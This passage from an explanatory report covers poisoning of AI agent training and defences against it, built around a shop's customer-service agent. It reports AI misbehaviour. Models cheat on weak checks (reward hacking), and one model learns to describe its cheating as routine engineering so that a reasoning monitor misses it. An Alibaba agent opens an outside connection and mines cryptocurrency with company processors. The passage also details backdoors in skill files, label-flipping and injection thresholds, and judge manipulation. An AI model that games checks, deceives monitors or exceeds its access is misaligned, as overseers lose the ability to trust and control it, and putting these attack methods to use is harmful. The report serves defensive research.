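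The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for answers to the same problem that didn't. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Some of the model's outputs then became finetuning data, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to instruct that model, too, not to mention goblins.

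The goblins appeared in ordinary conversations, where users and employees could see them and complain. It still took months to find the reward responsible. The shop would have far fewer clues about a leak that occurred only with a certain kind of order.

### Agents that write their own skills

Some agents improve without any change to their weights. After a batch of tasks, a model reads the traces and writes the lessons into skills, which are files of instructions that the agent loads for later tasks. For example, after a week of mistakes with gift cards, the shop's agent might write a skill called "refunds".

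In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who could only submit tasks, each with an instruction and a reference answer. The attackers could not edit the skills or the traces, or see which model the victim used. They added 20 poisoned tasks to sets of 40 or 50 clean ones, about 30 per cent of the total. The agent carried out the poisoned tasks itself, and the model that wrote the skills treated the attacker's rule as a useful lesson.

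The first set of attacks made the agent add something harmless to its output when the trigger appeared. Across four systems for writing skills and three benchmarks, the average success rate was 79.6 per cent (range 59.3 to 100). Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about one percentage point. The second set made the agent give wrong answers. With one system's skills, a Kimi model gave wrong answers to 80 per cent of the questions about tables that it would otherwise have got right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 54.1 per cent. In one test, the agent correctly added 11 and 13 to get 24, then followed its skill and answered 25.

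Unlike the shop's customers, these attackers could see the clean tasks and rehearse on their own copy of the system for several rounds, keeping the changes that helped. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) assumes the attacker is an ordinary user who can only submit requests and read the replies. Its attack succeeded 46 to 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model and system. But when Lin and colleagues tried the same method, it averaged 37.6 per cent and sometimes failed completely.

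An attacker who can contribute whole traces may need very few. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put three poisoned traces in batches of 30, from which a model wrote skill files. The attacker's instruction entered the skill files in 91 per cent of trials on one system and 61.5 per cent on another. One trace worked much less well than three, because the model looks for recurring patterns. Three were still enough in 22 of 25 trials when the batch contained 100 traces. The study measured only what the skill files contained, so it doesn't show how often an agent would have followed the instruction.

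Like a false help article, a poisoned skill is easier to repair than poisoned weights, because the shop can read the file, see when each line was added and restore an earlier version. But a skill takes effect as soon as the agent loads it, without a training run during which someone might notice a problem. If the system shares skills between users, one customer's requests can change how the agent treats all the others.

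### Defences and the evidence for them

**Reviewing tasks and checks as code.** The shop should treat a new task like a change to its software, and have someone other than the author read it and run automatic tests before it goes into use. The basic test is whether the check accepts a correct solution and rejects deliberately wrong ones. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, does this by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should or should not affect the result and observing the check's response.

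A review of this kind can be cheap. Rajan spent $14.36 on model calls for the SWE-bench experiments. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task before training and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. The count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In Rajan's audit, 61.9 per cent of the repair tests that a model wrote rejected the correct solution, so the shop has to run each new test on the correct solution before trusting it. Human work costs more. The maintainers of another coding benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Averaged over all 731, that rate implies about 276 hours for the shop's 500 practice tasks.

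A single review before training is not enough either. When Lu and colleagues had a model repair each task separately beforehand, it fixed only 9 of 256, and cheating was as common as with no repairs. They got their best results by repairing checks during training, as the model found new faults. The system accepted a repair only if the cheating attempt now failed and a known good solution still passed. Average cheating over the run fell from 36.9 to 0.06 per cent. Repairs were much less effective when they began after the model had learned to cheat. They stopped the cheating on training tasks within two steps, but the model still cheated on 86 per cent of attempts at new tasks with faulty checks.

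**A second, hidden check.** A vendor who wrote a task knows what its check will miss, so the team training the agent can add another check that the vendor never sees and reward only attempts that pass both. During training with an early version of the *Gaia2* check, an agent learned to write increasingly complicated code into its tool calls, which confused the judge model. Adding a general check of style stopped this.

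Lu and colleagues generated extra tests for tasks that had only two or three, which reduced cheating from 22.3 to 2.1 per cent. Zhang's experiment suggests that better tests may improve ability little, at least in small models, so the main benefit to the shop would be security.

A second check that scored every harmful response 0 might also have stopped the attack with poisoned maths tasks, because complying would have earned no more than refusing. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, and its success would depend on how well the check detected harm.

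**Scoring the steps as well as the outcome.** The shop's ordinary check gives the same score to an agent that grants a refund properly and one that leaks the customer's address on the way. Step-level scoring subtracts a penalty for each forbidden action:

r = r_outcome − λ Σ c(oᵢ, aᵢ),

where c is 1 if the action breaks a rule in that situation and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose four of eight attempts complete the refund, and two of those four also leak the address. With outcome scoring, all four have an advantage of +1. If λ is 1 and each leak is a single action, the two clean attempts have +1.73 and the two leaks −0.58, so training now discourages the leak.

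There are no published tests of this against deliberately poisoned tasks. The nearest evidence is a comparison by Lu and colleagues of several responses to cheating:

| Response to suspected cheating | Cheating during training | Cheating on new tasks | New tasks solved honestly within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a model that read the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
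| Penalty based on what the code did | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Removing the task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Repairing the check | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

The penalty based on reasoning failed because the model learned to describe its cheating as routine engineering. The shop's rules should therefore be based on tool calls and their destinations, not on the agent's explanations. But in this experiment, penalties based on actions hit more than ten times as many valid solutions as cheating ones, mostly because slow but correct programs ran out of time. A rule also covers only what its author thought of, and rules add no protection if the vendor writes them along with the task.

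**Isolated environments.** Isolation can mean keeping the agent away from the check, so that it can't edit the tests or read the expected answers. This works against tampering but doesn't help if the tests are too weak. Isolation alone repaired none of 32 tasks with weak tests. Rajan cites a project that combined an isolated check with repeated rounds of attack and repair, and reduced a strong model's success rate at cheating from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent.

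Another defence is to cut the training environment off from the internet. This would have prevented the attack by Lai and colleagues, which needed to reach an outside server during training. They also mention an Alibaba agent that opened an outside connection during reinforcement learning and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Monitoring of the training missed this, but the cloud provider's firewall caught it. The drawback, as with collecting traces, is that the shop has to build imitations of live services.

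**Comparing task suppliers.** Poisoned tasks must produce the bad behaviour during training so that it can be rewarded. In the maths experiment, 200 tasks with eight attempts each over five passes come to about 8,000 triggered attempts, and the developer could have recorded them all. The shop can count calls to unlisted servers, refunds outside the policy and similar actions for each supplier's tasks, and investigate any supplier with unusual counts. OpenAI found its faulty reward in much the same way, by comparing groups of users and then comparing outputs with and without the odd words.

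Counting can detect only the actions the shop has thought to count. Asking a model to look for anything suspicious is a poor substitute. In a sample of transcripts from Lai and colleagues, an AI auditor raised 22 alarms, of which one was correct. The shop could also mix in tasks that contain known loopholes, so that an automatic test can tell whether the agent has started to exploit them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes such tasks for evaluating models.

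The shop can withdraw a suspicious supplier's tasks the same way it withdraws that supplier's traces, but removing every task that ever raises an alarm is a bad general policy. When Lu and colleagues did this, they removed 251 of their 256 tasks in 55 steps, many because of false alarms, and the model cheated more than it did with no defence.

A new skill should be quarantined until it has passed some tests and a person has read the changes. Accuracy tests alone are not enough. SkillOpt, one of the systems that Lin and colleagues attacked, accepts a change only if performance on separate tasks doesn't fall, but the attack still succeeded on it 67 to 100 per cent of the time. The change did no harm on tasks without the trigger, so the test was unlikely to detect it. Luo and colleagues also report that skill scanners and guardrail models gave limited protection.

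The shop could require evidence from several unrelated customers before a lesson becomes a skill. Chen and colleagues explored such a gate, but only as a pilot. It has the same weakness as a cap on each supplier's traces, because one person can open several accounts. A human reader may do better, since the condition that triggers a backdoor in a skill has to be written in words, and someone who knows the business can ask why the size of a refund should depend on a reference code. The agent will keep mishandling gift cards until that person reads the file.

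## False labels from annotators, users and judging models

An automatic check can verify whether a refund reached the right customer, but not whether the shop's agent was rude or asked for a date of birth it didn't need. Developers rely on people or other models to judge these things. Label poisoning means falsifying those judgements. The attacker changes only the verdict, not the trace or answer, so that a failure is labelled a success or the worse of two replies is labelled the preferred one.

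A labeller can only choose among things the agent or its teacher has already done, whereas an attacker who injects new examples writes some of the content. False labels are therefore unlikely to teach the agent to leak if none of the shop's traces contains a leak. But if some do, perhaps because a tool provider planted text for the teacher to read, a dishonest labeller can make sure those traces get through the filters.

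Research on poisoned preferences began with chat models. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr used poisoned human feedback to plant a backdoor that made a model produce prohibited content after a trigger. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) injected preference pairs to change a model's sentiment towards chosen names, and *PoisonBench* (2024) measured how vulnerable different models were. The main experiments of 2025 and 2026 also used chat models, reward models or image generators, not agents. Their numbers may not apply to agent traces with dozens of steps.

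### How labels become a reward

A labeller usually sees a request x and two outputs, y and z, and says which is better. For an agent, y and z can be whole traces. Most of this research, including Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, uses the Bradley-Terry model of preferences:

P(y preferred to z | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

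Here r(x, y) is the reward, a score for how good y is as a response to x. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. A reward model learns the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If many people have judged the same pair and a share p of them preferred y, the learned difference is log(p / (1 − p)).

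Suppose the shop has 100 labels, each comparing an agent that checks a customer's identity before changing an address (y) with one that changes it straight away (z). When all the labels are honest, 90 mark y as better and 10 mark z as better. An attacker then flips some of the 90.

| Labels flipped | Labels for y and z | Learned difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 and 10 | +2.20 |
| 10 | 80 and 20 | +1.39 |
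| 20 | 70 and 30 | +0.85 |
| 40 | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 and 60 | −0.41 |

Training then moves the agent towards higher rewards while keeping it close to its starting behaviour, π_ref. In theory the result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ),

where a small τ lets the agent move further from where it started. Kusaka and colleagues used τ = 0.1. If the agent was equally likely to check or not at the start, a difference of −0.41 would make it skip the check about 98 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this, but a modest majority of false labels can still produce a very one-sided habit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on the labels without a separate reward model, has the same theoretical result.

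If the shop has 4,000 comparisons and only these 100 concern identity checks, 41 false labels, about 1 per cent of the total, are enough to reverse the preference. A real reward model isn't trained on each subject separately, so the other comparisons might offset some of the damage.

### How many false labels are enough

Which labels are false can matter more than how many. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons, most of them about safety, then repeated the training with some labels flipped. They flipped labels either at random or on the comparisons that contributed most to teaching safety. The scores below are for a model with 1 billion parameters, on a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

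| Labels flipped | Safety score, random flips | Safety score, chosen flips | Chat score, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

About 510 chosen label flips did more damage than 5,100 random ones, and the reward model's judgement of ordinary chat hardly changed. A developer that tested only general quality would have missed the attack. To choose the labels, Shi and colleagues needed a reward model trained on the same data and a way to interpret its internal activity, which a lone annotator wouldn't have. But an annotator can still find the comparisons about personal data by reading them. The study didn't train a chatbot with the reward model, so it doesn't show how much the chatbot would have changed.

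Kusaka and colleagues asked how few labels an attacker could change to achieve a given effect. Their attacker is an annotator who knows the whole dataset and can change any label, but can't edit the requests or outputs. A reward model scores outputs using a limited number of learned features. When there are many more comparisons than features, several different sets of false labels lead to the same reward, and the attacker can calculate which set is smallest.

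The researchers started from an existing attack that flipped 5 per cent of labels to make chat models long-winded. Their method needed 20 to 30 per cent fewer flips, depending on the model, on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, and 8 to 13 per cent fewer on one of 73,907. It did not reduce the number of flips on a set of 3,820, about the size of the shop's, because the models had more features than there were comparisons.

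Even after the largest reduction, the attack still used about 5,600 false labels, and it made the model's answers only 27 per cent longer, compared with 55 per cent for the original attack. The attack probably needed so many labels because it aimed to change every answer.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, report much smaller numbers. They analyse DPO for a simplified model with fixed features ψ. In that model, flipping the label on a comparison changes the training gradient, which determines the next update, by

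w β (ψ(x, y) − ψ(x, z)),

where w is +1 or −1 according to the original label, and β plays the same role as τ. The change is the same at every stage of training, so an attacker can work out in advance which flips add up to the desired effect. On data from a public preference collection, their attacks flipped 7 labels out of 50 and 10 out of 401.

But the researchers chose those flips first and defined the attacker's target as the policy the flips would produce. The tests therefore show that an attacker with a reachable target can find the right labels in a fraction of a second, but not that ten labels would be enough for a target someone would actually want. Yang and colleagues also prove that an attacker needs at least ‖g‖ / 2β flips, where g measures how strongly the clean data would push a model away from the target. A target that contradicts most of the clean data therefore takes more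 flips.

### Why adding pairs may take more than flipping labels

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied injection, in which the attacker designs new pairs and adds them to the existing ones. They calculated how many new pairs would be enough to force a model into a target policy, and that number grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. It is an upper bound, so a cleverer attack might need fewer pairs. Yang and colleagues treat it as the number an attacker needs, which the proofs don't establish.

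Nika and colleagues also derive a minimum for DPO:

new pairs ≥ 2⌈(λ / 2ξ) · (‖θ† − θ₀‖ − √ε)²⌉ − n.

Here θ† and θ₀ are the parameters of the target and starting models, ε is the error the attacker will accept, λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting parameters, ξ is a constant of about 0.28, and n is the number of clean pairs. Because the formula subtracts n, the minimum falls below zero when the clean dataset is large, and then it rules nothing out. This work therefore doesn't prove that injection needs a large poisoned set, although it may.

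The shop's 90-to-10 comparison shows how this fits with the small numbers for flipping. An attacker can produce a tie by flipping 40 labels or by adding 80 false ones. Flipping takes half as many because each flip removes a true vote as well as adding a false one. With 900 honest votes against 100, a tie takes 400 flips or 800 additions. Both attacks need more labels when there is more honest evidence on the question. Nika and colleagues' bounds have to cover targets that the clean data opposes throughout, while Yang and colleagues tested targets that a few flips could reach.

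Injection has one advantage over flipping, which is that the attacker can raise questions the clean data never touches, as a trigger does.

### Paid annotators

The usual protection against a bad annotator is to have several people label each item and take the majority. Suppose 5 per cent of annotators collude, the shop assigns three people to each item at random, and honest annotators are always right. The colluders decide the label only if at least two of the three are theirs:

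3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

With three annotators per item, colluding annotators would control about 29 of 4,000 comparison labels, or 0.7 per cent, scattered across every subject. With five annotators per item, the share falls to about 0.1 per cent. The shop pays for three or five times as many labels, and the protection weakens quickly as the number of colluders grows. If 20 per cent of annotators collude, they control about 10 per cent of the labels decided by a majority of three.

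This calculation assumes random assignment. Three labels on each of 4,000 items make 12,000 labels, of which the colluders supply 600. If annotators can choose their own items, the colluders can work in pairs and control 300 items of their choice, ten times as many as before. Reversing the preference for identity checks takes control of 41 items, or 82 labels, less than 1 per cent of the total. With random assignment, the same colluders would control on average fewer than one of the 100 identity-check comparisons.

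The shop should therefore decide who labels what, and should keep annotators from skipping items until they get the ones they want. It should draw the three annotators from different companies where it can, because a dishonest vendor would control every label if it supplied all three.

Honest mistakes also weaken majority voting. If honest annotators are wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong on 2.8 per cent of items even with no colluders. If 5 per cent of annotators collude, it is wrong on 5.7 per cent. This increase is about four times what it would be if honest annotators made no mistakes, because a single colluder can now win the vote when one honest annotator is wrong. Honest mistakes are likely to matter more for agents than for chatbots, since a person reading a forty-step trace can easily miss one bad tool call.

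**Hidden test items.** The shop can mix in items whose correct label it already knows. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, notes that annotation platforms already use such tests and give each labeller a trust score. General tests are unlikely to catch a careful attacker. An honest annotator who is wrong 10 per cent of the time will fail about 5 of 50 test items, and a colluder with the same error rate who also flips 1 per cent of labels will fail 5.4 on average. If the shop instead includes 20 test items about identity checks, the honest annotator will fail about 2 and a colluder who always reverses those labels will fail about 18. The shop therefore has to write test items for the kinds of behaviour it most fears an attacker would teach. It also has to replace the tests regularly, because annotators can share the answers.

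A trust score lets the shop give more weight to reliable annotators. A sensible weight for an annotator with accuracy a is log(a / (1 − a)), which is 2.2 for someone who is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60 per cent. An attacker can earn a high score on ordinary items and then mislabel the few that matter, so the shop should keep separate scores for sensitive subjects. Scores based on agreement with other annotators are less reliable than scores based on test items, because colluders can agree with one another.

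These checks are all meant to catch bad annotators. Duan and colleagues studied an attacker who supplies the items and leaves the labelling to honest people. The attacker altered images so that they looked normal to a person, but a reward model's image encoder detected different content in them. Annotators preferred these images for good reasons, and the reward model learned to prefer the hidden content. The study's attacks succeeded up to 96.88 per cent of the time, though in some of them the attacker also chose the labels. A trace vendor might similarly pair good service with a bad habit that reviewers tend to overlook, but this is untested. More annotators per item wouldn't help, because they would all be answering honestly.

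### Users whose ratings feed training

A user who rates an answer acts as an annotator without being hired as one, and usually nobody else labels the same item. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user who can write prompts and click "like" or "dislike", but can't write the model's answers. The user writes prompts that lead the model to give a false answer some of the time, then rewards the false answers. This combines label poisoning with injection, since the attacker also controls the user's side of the conversation.

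The team simulated such feedback and mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on the mix with KTO, a method that uses individual likes and dislikes instead of paired comparisons.

| Attacker's aim | Poisoned choice, multiple-choice test | Poisoned output, open-ended test |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 51 to 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
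| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The model's general knowledge scores barely changed. As in other poisoning experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time.

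New facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. In a preliminary test, the model gave false answers only 16 per cent of the time even when half of its 10,000 examples were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behaviour the model already has is easier than overwriting what it knows. If so, agents may be more exposed than the results on false facts indicate. An agent already knows how to skip an identity check, so teaching it to do so is more like teaching a model to write insecure code than to believe in a new animal.

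The training method may also matter. With DPO, the reported effect was 11 per cent in multiple-choice tests and 5 per cent in open-ended ones. This looks far weaker than the KTO results, although the researchers call the two comparable.

The shop could limit how many ratings it accepts from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100 poisoned ratings. The shop could also choose at random which sessions to ask about, as it does with paid annotators. If it asks after one session in twenty, an attacker would need about 2,000 sessions to submit 100 ratings. The shop would lose most of its free feedback, and the extra sessions might not deter an attacker willing to automate them.

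In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the false statement was already in the user's prompt, so the shop could discard a good rating when the agent's reply mostly repeats what the customer wrote. A safer policy is to use ratings only to decide which sessions an employee should read, and to train on the employee's label. That policy would also help with ratings from honest customers. Someone who gets a refund they weren't entitled to has good reason to give the agent five stars, and an agent trained directly on those ratings will learn to grant undeserved refunds.

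### Models that judge traces

Model judges are cheap and can't be bribed, but they can be manipulated through the traces they read. A trace includes product descriptions, customers' messages and tool replies written by outsiders, any of whom could add a sentence telling the judge that the agent did well. In the environment-poisoning experiment on web agents, poisoned traces got past two model judges even though the planted text was meant for the teacher. Text written for the judge and tested on the same model beforehand would probably get more traces through.

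Asking three judges and taking the majority is tempting, but the votes are worth much less if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 5 per cent of traces:

| How the judges' mistakes are related | Majority is wrong on |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7% of traces |
| Half of each judge's mistakes are common to all three | 2.7% |
| All three make exactly the same mistakes | 5% |

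Three copies of one model with slightly different instructions are likely to be near the bottom of the table. An attacker can make this worse by using text that has already fooled that model, and all three copies may then fail on the attacker's traces. Judges from different developers should help, though they may have learned from similar data or from one another's outputs.

The shop can measure how much two judges' mistakes overlap by giving both the same 400 traces with known faults. If each judge misses 5 per cent and their mistakes are independent, they should both miss the same trace about once. If they both miss about ten of the same traces, half of each judge's mistakes are shared, and adding a third judge of the same kind won't help much.

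Keeping untrusted text away from the judge deals with the problem more directly. The shop could give the judge a plain record of each tool call, the server that received the data and the final state of the database, and leave out the web pages and messages. It should also leave out the agent's explanations, because an agent that has followed planted instructions may repeat them to the judge. A model can also learn to fool a judge that reads its reasoning, as one did in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

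However, a judge often needs the context. Without the customer's delivery request, for example, it can't assess whether sending an address to a courier was right. The shop could have one model turn each message into a few fixed fields, such as the type of request and the order number, and show the judge only those. An attacker might still get a false value into a field, but could no longer send the judge free text. The shop could also judge each trace twice, with and without the outside text, and send it to a person if the verdict changes. That doubles the number of judging runs and will raise false alarms whenever the judge needed the context.

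People should also check a random sample of the labels. If 41 of the shop's 4,000 labels are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. But a single false label will look like an ordinary mistake, so the reviewer should then check other labels on the same subject.

### Training that tolerates false labels

Robust losses are training formulas designed to limit the damage from undetected false labels. Most assume that errors are random. If the shop knows that 10 per cent of labels flip at random, it can work out that a recorded split of 82 to 18 was really 90 to 10. This doesn't help against 41 deliberately chosen flips, because the overall error rate is then only about 1 per cent, and correcting for 1 per cent leaves a 49-to-51 result almost unchanged.

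The team behind the gradient attack later designed a defence against deliberate flips. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give each comparison the score

s = β ‖ψ(x, y) − ψ(x, z)‖,

which is the size of the change that flipping its label would cause. The score doesn't depend on which output won, so an attacker can't alter it by flipping the label. The defender assumes that there are at most K false labels and removes the K comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. Neither version tries to work out which labels are false.

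They tested the method on 160,000 comparisons with 30 per cent of the labels flipped, a rate they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels, where zero means no difference. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring comparisons, removing them reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. This is close to a best case, since the attack targeted the comparisons that the defence removes.

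The removal step gave a small gain against the paper's own targeted attack. Standard training with a penalty for moving far from the starting model gave a distance of 0.130, and adding the removal step lowered it to 0.118, a 9 per cent improvement.

The method discards a lot of data, 48,000 comparisons in this test. When there are fewer false labels, losing good data can do more harm than the attack. The defender also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, more good data is wasted. The guarantee covers only simplified models with fixed features, though the team has run some preliminary tests on small neural networks.

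The defence may have a further weakness with agents. Two traces that differ only in whether the agent checked the customer's identity are nearly identical, so a comparison between them would probably get a low score and stay in the training set. The defence would then remove few false labels from an attacker targeting that step.

Shi and colleagues' ranking may be more useful, because it measures how each comparison affects what a model learns about a particular subject. On data that nobody had deliberately poisoned, removing the 4 per cent of comparisons that ranked lowest for safety raised the small model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. The shop could also use the top of the ranking to choose which comparisons to send to extra annotators. Getting two more opinions on each of the 510 most influential comparisons would add only 1 per cent to the cost of labelling all 102,000.

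## What data filtering catches and what it lets through

After labelling its traces, the shop filters them to decide which to train on. Most filters exist to remove poor work, but developers hope they will also remove poison. Two rates measure how well a filter does this. The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples it removes. Both matter, because a filter that discarded every example would have a perfect detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

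### What each filter measures

| Filter | What it measures | Why a corrupted trace may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the session ended in the right state | The agent finishes the task and also does something extra |
| Quality ranking | Whether a judging model finds the actions sensible | All the other steps are competent |
| Deduplication | Whether two examples are nearly the same | The poisoned examples differ from one another |
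| Guardrail model | Whether a piece of text or an action looks unsafe | The action would be normal in another session |
| Anomaly detection | Whether an example differs statistically from the rest | Most of the trace is ordinary work |
| Influence estimate | How much an example changes the model's behaviour | The change appears only on inputs the shop hasn't tried |

The shop's success filter checks only the final state of the order database, which doesn't record what the agent sent elsewhere, so a trace that completes its task and also leaks the customer's details will pass. The shop could reject any session that contains a call the task didn't need, but this would also discard many good traces, because agents often look up the same order twice or open the wrong record first.

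Quality ranking has a similar weakness, which is how the environment-poisoned web examples passed two model judges. Deduplication might do slightly better, although it isn't designed to catch poisoned data. In the direct attack on web data, each poisoned pair was an altered copy of a clean one, so a near-duplicate filter could detect the similarity. But it would then have to keep one of the two, with no basis for choosing the clean one.

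### Four guardrail models on poisoned traces

A guardrail model classifies text or actions as safe or unsafe. Companies mostly use these models to monitor deployed chatbots and agents, but a developer can also run one on training data. Boisvert and colleagues tested four of them on their poisoned datasets. Each cell below gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Guardrail model | Web, direct poison | Customer service, direct poison | Web, environment poison | Customer service, environment poison |
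|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the best detection rate on directly poisoned traces, at 7.8 per cent, but it also flagged 51.8 per cent of the clean customer-service data. The false alarms came from personal data such as addresses and card numbers, which are common in retail sessions and which the model flagged whether or not anyone was stealing them. In the environment-poisoned traces, it tended to flag the customer's message and miss the tool reply that contained the attack. The researchers counted a detection only if the model flagged the right turn, which helps explain why it scored lower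 on poisoned data than on clean data.

If the shop discarded every trace with a flag anywhere in it, it would remove more of the poison but also lose about half of its clean traces. Poisoned traces contain the same addresses and card numbers, so perhaps half of those would go too, which is much the same result as discarding half of all traces at random.

The guardrails also checked actions without considering their context. A directly poisoned trace contains some harmless-looking text and a tool call that would be legitimate if the customer had asked for it, but no suspicious instructions.

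Environment-poisoned traces are easier to spot because they include the instructions that misled the teacher. AprielGuard caught 69.3 per cent of them on the web with no false alarms, but only 9.7 per cent in customer service, where the instructions arrived in a tool's reply. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected text misled these guardrails as well as the teacher. The evidence for that is thin, because both models had caught less than 1 per cent of the direct poison and so had little room to get worse.

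A much simpler filter might have done better on these datasets. The poisoned traces all sent data to a server the attacker had chosen, so checking every call against a list of the servers the shop uses should have found them. The researchers didn't test this check, and it would fail against an attacker who used only approved channels. They point out that a backdoor could instead change permissions, delete data or send an email through a connector the company already trusts.

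### How much poison is left

A developer who ran AprielGuard over the 1,242 environment-poisoned web examples would still have about 381 of them at a detection rate of 69.3 per cent. Boisvert and colleagues give the number as 372. When they poisoned web data directly, 225 examples were enough to have some effect. To leave fewer than that, the filter would need a detection rate of at least

1 − 225 / 1,242 ≈ 82 per cent.

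This assumes the two experiments have the same threshold, which is uncertain. The 225 examples contained a harmless-looking trigger, while the environment-poisoned ones contained explicit instructions, and the experiments seem to have used different student models. Instructions may be easier to learn from, so fewer than 225 might be enough. But 225 was only the point at which the attack first worked, so a developer might tolerate somewhat more. Even a perfect filter would not have made the web student safe, because the injection already succeeded against it 41 per cent of the time before anyone trained it.

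Filtering does worse on the customer-service data, where the best guardrail misses 158 of 200 poisoned traces. In the direct test, 100 poisoned traces were enough for a 97 per cent attack success rate.

More generally, a filter that must leave no more than T of P poisoned examples needs a detection rate of 1 − T/P. If the shop takes 40 traces, the largest dose that had no effect, as its limit, the required rate rises quickly with the size of the attack:

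| Poisoned traces supplied | Detection rate needed to leave 40 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 4,000 | 99% |

*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, illustrates how accurate screening has to be with a filter that detects 99.9 per cent of poisoned examples. If an attacker sent 40,000 of them, the filter would still miss 40. An attacker who can send unlimited data can defeat a better filter by sending more, so filtering works best alongside a cap on each supplier. If the cap limits an attacker with three accounts to 120 traces, a filter has to catch only two-thirds of them to leave the same 40.

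The shop can get more from a weak guardrail if a person reads what it flags. On the directly poisoned web data, AprielGuard would flag about 14 of 454 poisoned examples and 279 of 45,000 clean ones. One flagged example in 21 would be poisoned, compared with one in 100 in a random sample. A reader who found one leak could search the dataset for calls to the same server and remove the other examples that contain them. In customer service, however, the same model flagged clean data more often than poisoned data, so reading traces at random would probably work better.

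### Guards that read the whole trace

Newer guardrails assess an entire session. *AgentDoG* (2026) introduces a model trained to judge and diagnose complete traces, and describes a common way to score ordinary guardrails on agents. The evaluator splits the trace into turns, has the guardrail judge each one, and calls the trace unsafe if the guardrail flags any exchange between user and agent. With this method, a guardrail that wrongly flags 1 per cent of turns will flag about 18 per cent of clean twenty-turn traces. The method also ignores turns in which the agent responds to a tool, which is where the shop's leak would occur.

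*StepGuard* (2026) goes further and reports whether the trace is safe, whether it contains a source of risk, what kind of risk that is, and which step went wrong. This could help with environment poisoning, because the shop could tell traces in which the teacher ignored an injection from those in which it obeyed, and discard only the latter.

A third approach, in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), computes a score from a model's internal activity instead of asking the model to write a verdict. The paper also describes two benchmarks for such guards, TraceSafe and ATBench, which both include risks that emerge only over several steps.

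All of this addresses the complaint that guardrails judge actions in isolation. But the developers of these tools designed them to recognise unsafe behaviour by agents, and poisoned training data is harder to catch because the attacker chose the bad step to look routine. A guard that reads the customer's request can detect that nobody asked for a courier, but without the shop's rules it can't determine that the returns process never contacts an outside server.

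### Anomaly detection

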